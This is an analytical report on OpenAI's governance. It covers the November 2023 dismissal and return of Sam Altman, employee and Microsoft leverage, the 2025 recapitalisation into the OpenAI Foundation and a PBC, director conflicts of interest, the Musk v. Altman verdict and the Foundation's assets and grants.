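Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a tender offer in which OpenAI's employees could sell some of their shares. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* reports that Thrive put the deal on hold and signalled that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. The staff therefore had a financial reason to want him back even before they organised a protest.

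Altman's side also began to campaign. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup". Chris Lehane, a political strategist, wanted an aggressive social media campaign that blamed effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks to do the most good. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to the movement, and McCauley sat on the board of a charity linked to it. The directors had not given the staff a detailed explanation to counter this one.

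On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready to file in Washington State when state offices opened on Monday.

### The talks with Anthropic

The directors were looking for their own alternative. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalls a board call, probably on Saturday, in which Toner described a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then spoke to a group from Anthropic that included Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela. Sutskever remembered Anthropic's leaders as excited but concerned about practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. The Information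 reported that a deal could have put Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI in 2020, in charge of it.

Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner disputed his account on social media after the deposition became public, according to the Marketing AI Institute. At the trial in 2026, she called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Lopatto, 2026).

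Both witnesses therefore agree that the board considered a merger, but disagree about how much the directors wanted one. It is also unclear who proposed it. The Marketing AI Institute wrote that Sutskever had said Toner suggested it, but he testified that he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

The proposal made some sense because the board needed a chief executive whom researchers would respect. But the directors were discussing it a day after the dismissal, when they should already have known who would run the company.

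### Sunday and Monday

Confino, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Murati tried to rehire Altman and Brockman in different roles. On Sunday the board replaced her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new research team at Microsoft. He also said he looked forward to working with Shear, so Microsoft was preparing both to keep supplying OpenAI and to hire the people who left it.

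By Monday, staff had organised a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless all the remaining directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* reported that day that more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed. That evening, Confino reported more than 700 signatures from roughly 750 employees, or about 93 per cent.

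Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X. The other three directors still had a majority without him, so they could have refused to resign. But they had lost the support of the only director who worked at the company and of the interim chief executive they had first chosen.

The letter also quoted a remark made to OpenAI's executives, who had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her position followed from the nonprofit's purpose, which was to benefit humanity, not to keep a particular company alive. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but that in November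 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

The law firm Foley & Lardner doubted that directors could legally ignore the interests of investors and employees in favor of humanity's. OpenAI had a partial answer, because it had warned investors that they might lose everything and should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The practical objection to Toner's position was stronger. Letting OpenAI collapse would have served its mission only if this made AI safer. After Microsoft's announcement, a collapse would probably have meant that the same researchers continued their work at Microsoft, under a board with no duty to put safety before profit. Understanding AI argued that this would shift power to companies that might care less about safety, without slowing the technology much.

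### Why the staff signed

The tender offer gave many employees a lot to lose. It would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion, up from $29 billion earlier in the year. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the old valuation would have held about $3 million at the new one, ignoring any dilution from new shares. She could also have sold some of her shares for cash, which OpenAI's staff had rarely been able to do.

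*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review of March 2025, reports that outside investors considered valuing the company's equity at zero after the dismissal. The sale of employees' shares closed in February 2024, after Altman's return, at a valuation of $80 billion, according to the chapter. No public record shows how much each employee stood to make, so the total valuation is weak evidence of any one person's motives.

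Employees had reasons besides money to sign. Many admired Altman, and colleagues called and messaged some who hesitated, pleading with them to sign. Others worried about what would happen to their work. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed only because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She believed Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart.

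Campbell's testimony shows how Microsoft's offer changed the choice for employees who might have sympathised with the board. Choosing a more cautious OpenAI over Altman might have left them at a company with hardly any staff. But she was testifying more than two years later as a witness for Musk, and one person's account can't show how many of the other 700 people thought the same way.

Sutskever also had a large stake in the company. He testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not concerned about losing his equity. His lawyer did not let him say how much it was worth. He had voted to dismiss Altman despite having that stake, which suggests that money was not his only consideration.

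### When employees decide to leave

Each employee's decision depended partly on what she thought her colleagues would do. A simple model can illustrate this. Suppose an employee's equity is worth *E* if the company survives and nothing if it collapses. A rival offers her a package worth *M*. She expects a share *q* of her colleagues to leave, and the chance that the company collapses is also *q*. If she cares only about the expected payoff, she leaves when:

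(1 − *q*) × *E* < *M*

This is the same as *q* > 1 − *M*/*E*. If *M* is 80 per cent of *E*, she leaves once she expects more than 20 per cent of her colleagues to go. If *M* is 30 per cent of *E*, that threshold rises to 70 per cent.

The same group of employees can therefore all stay or all leave, even if nothing about the company or the rival's offer changes. Each does better by leaving if she expects the others to leave, and by staying if she expects them to stay and her equity is worth more than the offer.

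OpenAI's staff could estimate *q* from the public signatures. The 500 signatures counted on Monday were about 71 per cent of 700 employees, already just above the higher of the two thresholds. An employee who believed that every signatory would leave had a reason to go even if the rival's offer was worth only 30 per cent of her equity.

The investors and Microsoft also lowered the threshold. Suppose an employee has equity worth $5 million and a job offer worth $1.5 million. She leaves if she expects more than 70 per cent of her colleagues to go. If investors pull out of a share sale and her equity falls to $2.5 million, the threshold drops to 40 per cent. If Microsoft then offers to match nearly all of her remaining equity, it falls close to zero.

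Yet only a handful of employees seem to have resigned before Altman's return. One reason is that the model makes the employee choose immediately, whereas Microsoft had assured all of OpenAI's staff that it would have jobs for them. If she can wait and still take the rival's offer after a collapse, staying is worth:

(1 − *q*) × *E* + *q* × *M*

This is more than *M* whenever *E* is greater than *M* and the company has some chance of surviving. She has no financial reason to leave first, but she has a good reason to sign a letter, because she loses little by signing and it may bring back the chief executive whose removal put her equity at risk. Some signatories may therefore have been bluffing, but the board could not tell which ones.

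The model also treats all employees as equally important, but losing 20 researchers who know how to train the largest AI models might do more damage than losing 200 other people. Employees also hold different amounts of equity, and some would refuse a better offer because they dislike the rival. The calculation omits loyalty, pressure from colleagues and Campbell's worry about safety.

Microsoft estimated that matching the pay and unvested equity of OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella confirmed that figure under oath, but Microsoft never had to show that it would pay.

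### What Microsoft could do

The most obvious threat Microsoft could make was to withhold computing power. According to the Harvard chapter, Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. OpenAI's finance chief later wrote that the company had relied on a single compute provider at that time. None of the messages GeekWire described contains a threat to cut OpenAI off, but the directors could hardly have ignored the possibility.

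Carrying out such a threat would have hurt Microsoft badly, because it had built its own products on OpenAI's models and had diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" and said that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". A memo Smith sent to Microsoft's board in January 2023 had projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. Microsoft's share price also fell when news of the dismissal broke.

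Hiring the staff was a more credible threat because Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, so it could keep much of what it had paid for and would not have to start again. Nadella told an interviewer during the crisis that "we are below them, above them and around them", and testified that he meant the technology. If OpenAI imploded, he said, "It all just doesn't disappear", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, told Confino that the directors had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter".

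Nadella presented the subsidiary as a fallback, not an attempt to take over OpenAI. He testified that it was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing the researchers to a competitor would have been worse. He had reason to fear this, since Google and Musk's xAI would have been glad to hire them. Nadella was defending Microsoft, a defendant in the lawsuit, but his testimony is consistent with the company's actions. Until the end, Microsoft kept open both the subsidiary and Altman's return to OpenAI.

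Microsoft also had an effective veto over OpenAI's "major decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, mergers and dissolution, according to an internal OpenAI memo from 2019. Investors voted on these decisions in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. The directors could therefore dismiss Altman without Microsoft's consent, but they might have needed it to merge with Anthropic.

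The directors' one contractual threat against Microsoft was to declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, which under the agreement then in force would have ended Microsoft's access to the company's future models. But they could not credibly have made that declaration in November 2023, and it would not have stopped researchers from leaving.

### What the investors wanted

Thrive made the clearest demand, because its money depended on Altman's return. The other venture capital investors, including Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, had no say in OpenAI's governance. They could try public or private pressure, and perhaps withhold future money, depending on the terms of their investments.

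By Monday Nadella was calling for broader changes to how OpenAI was governed, and complained that "Surprises are bad". He left it unclear whether Microsoft wanted its own directors (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). Some commentators had already criticised him for letting Microsoft depend so heavily on OpenAI without securing a board seat (Kahn, 2023, *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*).

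Thrive's condition gave any employee who hoped to sell shares a reason to want Altman back, because it required his return. Nadella's call for better governance did not require it, and Nadella had publicly backed the board's two interim chief executives on Friday and Sunday.

### Choosing the new directors

On Tuesday morning Altman told Nadella and Scott that talks over a new board looked "reasonably positive". Shear was in contact with the remaining directors, while Altman asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible members. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* lists the names, which the court released during the trial.

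Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Scott added a "strong, strong no". Nadella also opposed Bing Gordon, whom Scott had suggested before learning that Gordon was a former Amazon director. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their links to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. Microsoft's executives proposed or discussed more than a dozen people in all.

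Nadella described these messages as suggestions that the board could have ignored. Asked what Microsoft could have done in that case, he answered "None", The American Bazaar reported. The choice of directors partly supports his account, since none of Microsoft's preferred candidates joined at first. Larry Summers joined even though Smith had called him "mercurial" and "too risky".

Altman asked executives at Microsoft, which had offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff, whether they could "live with" his final proposal. Neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, became a director in March 2024. Microsoft could not choose OpenAI's directors, but its objections probably made some candidates harder to appoint.

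None of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella said he did not think safety had been the problem, and that the board needed enough "maturity" to ensure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". This is a reasonable priority for an investor, but a board whose purpose was to make AI benefit humanity also needed people who could judge whether AI was safe.

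### The settlement

OpenAI announced the settlement on Tuesday night. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor joined as chair and Summers as the third member. The new directors had to recruit a larger board, improve OpenAI's governance and oversee an independent review of what had happened.

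Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but they secured the independent investigation they had demanded. Altman agreed to it even though he could have lost his job as a result. Smith warned him, "Your future would be decided by Larry". In his messages to Microsoft, Altman called the arrangement "bullshit" but said he would accept it to save the company.

D'Angelo's seat on the board also meant that a director who had voted for the dismissal would help choose future directors. The staff had demanded that every director resign, so this was a real concession.

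The nonprofit also kept its powers. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from the time, reported that the new directors could still appoint and remove board members by majority vote and answered only to themselves. It quoted an investor who complained that the structure "defies corporate physics". Investors may have wanted to end nonprofit control, but they did not achieve that in November 2023.

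Most of the old board's other gains were temporary. Taylor and Summers joined after close conversations with Altman, and Altman regained his board seat in 2024, after the review ended. Campbell testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. The nonprofit kept its right to dismiss the chief executive, but its next directors had seen most of the people who used it lose their board seats.

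Meyer (2023) called the outcome "pretty ideal" for Microsoft, which avoided the $25 billion cost of hiring OpenAI's staff and kept its main AI supplier intact.

### The amoral drift argument

Some legal scholars think the board's defeat shows a deeper problem with mission-driven companies. The Harvard chapter builds on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about "amoral drift" in companies with many small shareholders.

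Suppose most of a company's shareholders would accept lower profits to avoid pollution. A bidder who plans to pollute offers them a high price for their shares. Each shareholder knows that her few shares will hardly affect the outcome, so she may sell even though she would prefer the company to stay clean. The directors can foresee this, and may let the company pollute to raise the share price and avoid a takeover, against the wishes of most shareholders.

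Hart and Zingales suggest protecting the mission by taking power away from ordinary shareholders, for example with special voting shares or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI had done this, but the Harvard chapter argues that the main threat came from "superstakeholders" rather than ordinary shareholders. Superstakeholders are employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without.

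Start-ups cannot afford to pay scarce researchers entirely in cash, so they also offer equity, which makes the researchers superstakeholders with a reason to favour profitable but risky decisions. Microsoft was in a similar position because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a claim on its profits. As a company grows, its staff and suppliers stand to lose more if the board puts the mission ahead of profit.

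The chapter considers ways to reduce this pressure. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and some harms might appear only years after employees received their shares. The company could instead borrow money on terms that penalise it for abandoning its mission, and use the money to pay staff in cash. But it might find few investors willing to lend on those terms, particularly in the amounts that AI companies need.

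In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Harvard legal scholar Roberto Tallarita drew a similar but more limited warning from the crisis. He accepted that good corporate governance could help during a "transitional phase", but argued that it could not replace government regulation of catastrophic risks in the long run, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). That conclusion could be right even if a better board would have won the 2023 dispute.

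Thrive and Microsoft put pressure on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but the staff's threat to leave was at least as important, and some employees signed the letter for reasons that had little to do with profit. A commentary in Fortune (2026) therefore oversimplifies these events when it says "The capital won" and claims that each of OpenAI's legal forms collapsed because of the money the company needed.

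The Harvard chapter also claims more than its evidence supports. It says that corporate governance tools "have failed, and will continue to fail" to prevent amoral drift at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also says that it can only speculate about what happened at OpenAI. One board's defeat cannot show that every mission structure will fail, especially when that board made so many avoidable mistakes.

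### Could a better-prepared board have won?

The opposing explanation is that OpenAI's directors lost because they had not prepared. Foley & Lardner criticised them for appointing two interim chief executives in quick succession, giving Microsoft only minutes' notice and apparently disregarding the tender offer. They had no clear plan for answering questions from staff and investors, which left Altman's allies to shape the story. The firm also thought announcing the dismissal on a Friday before a holiday week had backfired, because the press had little else to cover.

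Sutskever's testimony supports much of this. He again criticized the board's haste and inexperience, and told the jury that it had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Foley & Lardner had been unsure whether the directors consulted anyone before acting. It seems they did, but that their advisers did not prepare them for what followed.

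Better preparation would have helped the board most before Sunday night. Until then, the staff had no public offer from Microsoft, and Nadella was still supporting Murati. The directors could have used those two days to introduce a chief executive whom the researchers trusted and to explain why Altman had to be dismissed. In the model, employees would then have expected fewer colleagues to leave, and so would have been more likely to stay themselves.

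The board could also have tried to protect the tender offer by asking Thrive to commit to the sale whoever ran the company, or by waiting until the sale had closed to dismiss Altman. Waiting carried a risk, because employees who had sold shares would have had less equity to keep them at OpenAI. But they would also have had less reason to blame the directors for costing them money.

The board could not have fixed other weaknesses in a few weeks. It could not replace Microsoft's data centres, cancel Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology or stop Microsoft from hiring researchers. Asking Thrive for a commitment could also have exposed the planned dismissal, and a long delay would have risked the board's majority.

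Any board would therefore have faced heavy pressure over this decision, as the pessimists argue, but their view that defeat was certain is less convincing. Microsoft preferred a stable OpenAI to a $25 billion rescue, and Nadella's public statements suggest that he might have accepted another chief executive who could keep the staff. But the board chose Murati, who wanted Altman back, and then Shear, who took over a day after Microsoft had prepared a company to hire OpenAI's employees.

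## OpenAI's restructuring: what control the nonprofit kept

The settlement of November 2023 left the nonprofit with every legal power it had held before the crisis, but within a year OpenAI's need for money put those powers in question. In October 2024 investors bought into the company at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that would turn their investment into debt if OpenAI did not convert its for-profit arm. The nonprofit's directors could still refuse a conversion, but the company would then have owed the investors billions.

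In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended nonprofit control. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition that opposed the plan, points out that the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder. The press put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 per cent of the company, depending on the valuation.

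Refusing the restructuring became more expensive in 2025. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, reportedly approved $22.5 billion for OpenAI on condition that the restructuring went through, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

### The opposition and the reversal

Before the plan existed, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) had made the legal case against it in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*. They argued that coverage of Altman's dismissal had focused on the wrong actor. In their view, OpenAI was a set of entities built to advance a charity's legal purposes, so those purposes mattered more than who ran the business. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), later described a nonprofit's purpose as a binding commitment to the public that is legally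 hard to abandon. She and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz opposed the conversion in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, made a similar argument to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that April. The signatories wrote that OpenAI was trying to build AGI, but that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. They thought a charity could not pursue that mission by handing control of the technology to a profit-making company. A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the same month.

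On 5 May 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. On 15 May, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

The attorneys general succeeded partly because OpenAI depended on capital, which was also why the board had lost in 2023. Investors had made their money conditional on a restructuring, and OpenAI could hardly complete one while the two attorneys general were ready to challenge it in court. Delay therefore hurt the company more than it hurt them. They also did not have to keep researchers happy or find another supplier of computing power.

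The coalition still objected to the revised plan. In a second letter, Not For Private Gain argued that a controlling shareholder has weaker powers than a board that manages the business directly. It added that the attorneys general supervise the nonprofit, so they would lose oversight of any power the nonprofit gave up.

### What the Foundation received and gave up

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held a 26 per cent stake at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

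The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the further the price exceeds that level. In exchange, the nonprofit lost its claim on exceptional profits. Under the old structure, it would have received any profit above 100 times the value of investors' original holdings, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Outsiders can't judge whether this was a good exchange, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the profit caps or the full terms of the warrant.

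The nonprofit gave up authority as well as money. Its board used to manage the whole enterprise, and OpenAI had promised to reserve control of AGI for the nonprofit. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had also excluded AGI, which gave the directors one contractual threat against their largest partner. That exclusion is gone, according to the coalition's 2025 statement. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, Fortune (2025) reported, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

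The Foundation's remaining control rests on a special class of shares called Class N. According to the memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the business or its material assets, or amend its governance guidelines. It needs the same approval to issue new stock that can vote on directors, with narrow exceptions for certain ordinary shares.

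The Foundation's power to remove directors is not exclusive. The company's certificate of incorporation also lets two-thirds of the shareholders remove a director, as the coalition found, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation holds a share *s* of the votes and opposes the removal, the fraction of all other votes needed is:

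(2/3) ÷ (1 − *s*)

While the Foundation holds 26 per cent, the other shareholders would need 90 per cent of their combined votes to remove a director it wanted to keep. Microsoft would have to agree, along with holders of about 84 per cent of the votes belonging to employees and the remaining investors. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10 per cent, the others would need 74 per cent of their votes. Even if they removed the director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

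On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, they balance profit against the company's public purpose, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do. Some decisions, such as lobbying against a safety law, could fall under either rule, and Not For Private Gain (2026) complains that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

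The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its members regularly receive. He has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay.

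A less noticed term, which may prove just as useful, requires the company to give the Foundation the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This gives the Foundation's directors a contractual way to address the problem Aghion and Tirole describe, in which a superior cannot judge a better-informed subordinate's proposals. For instance, they could ask for OpenAI's engineers to run tests that management had not planned. But the Foundation has to request this support, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

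### Who can enforce the terms

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained much the same commitments in separate documents. Delaware made them a condition of its statement of no objection, and its attorney general can sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. California's are in a signed agreement that gives the Superior Court in San Francisco jurisdiction over disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

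| Term | Who can act on a breach | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | The Foundation; both attorneys general | While the Foundation holds its Class N shares |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The Foundation, by replacing directors; both attorneys general | Until the Foundation approves a change to the company's certificate |
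| SSC can halt a release | The Foundation, under a contract with the company; both attorneys general | No end date, but the Foundation can change the committee's authority after notifying California |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Both attorneys general | Due within a year of the recapitalisation, with no minimum period of service |
| Company provides staff and resources | The Foundation; both attorneys general | Until the Foundation agrees in writing to end the contract |
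| Company publishes a yearly report on its mission | Both attorneys general | While the agreements last |

Several of these terms will last only if the Foundation's directors choose to keep them. The directors can give up the Class N shares, and would lose most of their control over the company if they did. They must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before they consent to a sale of control, a change of mission or a reduction of their own rights. The notice gives him time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but he has no veto and would have to persuade a judge to stop the change.

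The memorandum also sets no penalties, so a court would have to choose a remedy. That would be fairly simple for a missing annual report, but it is much harder to see what a judge could do once the company had released a model against the committee's wishes, particularly if customers or criminals had already copied the model's output or learned to misuse it.

Members of the public cannot enforce the memorandum themselves. They also cannot see exactly what authority the SSC has, because the memorandum defines it by reference to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. The contract that gives the SSC its "effective approval right" goes to the attorney general, not to the public. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor and one of the three scholars who wrote about OpenAI's subsidiaries in 2024, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that companies have to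 publish so little about themselves that outsiders struggle to judge how well they are governed.

### Dismissing the chief executive after 2025

In 2023 four of six directors could dismiss Altman in a single vote. Dismissing the chief executive now seems to be harder, because bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The newsletter was relaying an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk paid as an expert witness, so the claim comes from one side of a lawsuit. However, OpenAI could produce the bylaws if Schizer had misread them.

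In the autumn of 2026, the Foundation's board had eleven members, nine of whom, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the other eight are the company's only non-employee directors, dismissing him requires six of their votes, so three of them can block it. Kolter and the other Foundation-only director cannot vote on his dismissal.

The Foundation has a slower route to dismissing the chief executive. A majority of its board, six of the eleven, could replace the company's directors with people willing to do it. At least four of those six would also sit on the company's board, so they would be voting to remove colleagues and possibly themselves.

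A board that needs two steps to dismiss a chief executive has more time to prepare an explanation and line up a successor, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023. But Altman's allies would have more time to organise, and staff and investors could threaten the company as easily as they could then. On balance, the change makes a hasty dismissal less likely but also makes it harder to carry out a justified one.

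### Nine directors on two boards

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. This argument has some merit, because Foundation directors who never attended the company's meetings would know even less about its models than the old board knew about ChatGPT.

But OpenAI already has another way to keep the Foundation's directors informed. Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attend the company's board meetings without a vote. They can hear what management tells the company's directors but owe no duty to its shareholders. The Foundation could arrange the same for all its directors.

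The other nine are in a difficult position because their duties change with the meeting. Suppose the company's board votes to oppose a state law that would delay profitable products. In that meeting, a director may weigh the cost to shareholders. At the Foundation's meeting an hour later, she must consider only the charity's mission and ask whether the company's directors, including herself, served it well enough to keep their seats.

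The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Aprill thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier plan would have, but says of the directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

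Not For Private Gain also raised the possibility in 2025 that, if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal to the company first, their power to choose its board would mainly protect them and management against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered special voting rights in February 2025 as a defence against a hostile bid from Musk. Such rights can therefore protect a mission or entrench the people in charge, depending on who sits on the Foundation's board.

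To limit the problem, the attorneys general required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties, although the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide it. They also required that, within a year, one more director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board.

OpenAI met that requirement by appointing Christiano about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page critical of the company, called this the bare minimum and suspected it was a public relations move after a serious safety incident that summer. The page understates how relevant his expertise is to the Foundation's safety powers. Still, under California's memorandum, a "current" director was to serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to that role. Both words suggest that an existing director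 would give up a seat on the company's board. None did, and two new directors, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026.

### Personal stakes in OpenAI's suppliers and partners

The evidence in Musk's lawsuit also drew attention to OpenAI leaders' stakes in other companies. *OpenAI Report Card* lists OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip-maker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. Altogether, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, he has more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

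Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. Vélez and Vince run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website, according to Not For Private Gain's 2026 report.

These interests differ in how much their holders could gain. A director whose bank buys OpenAI's software gains little from any one board decision. A chief executive who owns part of a supplier could gain a great deal if OpenAI overpays it, and so could a director who has a similar stake and is supposed to supervise him. But a stake does not prove that anyone acted improperly, because OpenAI needs huge amounts of chips and electricity and might have chosen the same suppliers even if its leaders had owned no part of them.

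Who approved each deal matters more than the size of the holdings, because Delaware law protects a contract if informed directors with no stake in it approved it in good faith. Altman, D'Angelo and Taylor would each need to recuse themselves from decisions that affect their own interests, and the remaining directors would need advice from someone other than the recused directors.

OpenAI counts everyone on the Foundation's board except Altman as an independent director. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent and to have no interest that "could compromise their judgment", but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies. It also requires "conflict of interest policies" but doesn't specify when a director must withdraw from a discussion or whether the public may read them. So outsiders cannot tell from the memorandum whether anyone had to withdraw from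 the Cerebras decision.

According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk sued over the change in OpenAI's purpose, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission in pursuit of profit. His main legal claim was breach of charitable trust. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted that finding, and Musk said he would appeal.

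The verdict was based on when Musk sued, so it did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to run the organisation as a charity. It also did not decide whether the recapitalisation was fair to the nonprofit, whether nine directors who sit on both the nonprofit and company boards can protect the mission, or whether any of the supplier contracts was improper.

It also left the attorneys general free to act. They had not joined Musk's lawsuit, and California's memorandum provides that its terms do not determine either party's rights in any other litigation. Bonta relied on what OpenAI had told him when he agreed not to object, and he reserved his rights in case any of it proved inaccurate.

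### The Foundation's money and the planned share sale

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it held shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are presumably the warrant. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain valued the equity stake at close to $200 billion.

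The nonprofit's giving has grown from a very low base. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up the for-profit subsidiary, and it gave away $7.6 million in 2024. It awarded about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year for health research, the effects of AI on jobs and mental health, and preparation for AI's risks, which it calls AI resilience.

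By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The approved grants equal about 0.6 per cent of its assets at the end of 2025. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5 per cent of their investments a year. The same percentage of the OpenAI Foundation's assets would be more than $8 billion, but it is not a private foundation and its shares are hard to sell. It has also promised $25 billion without a timetable, which would take about 17 years at the current rate of grant approvals.

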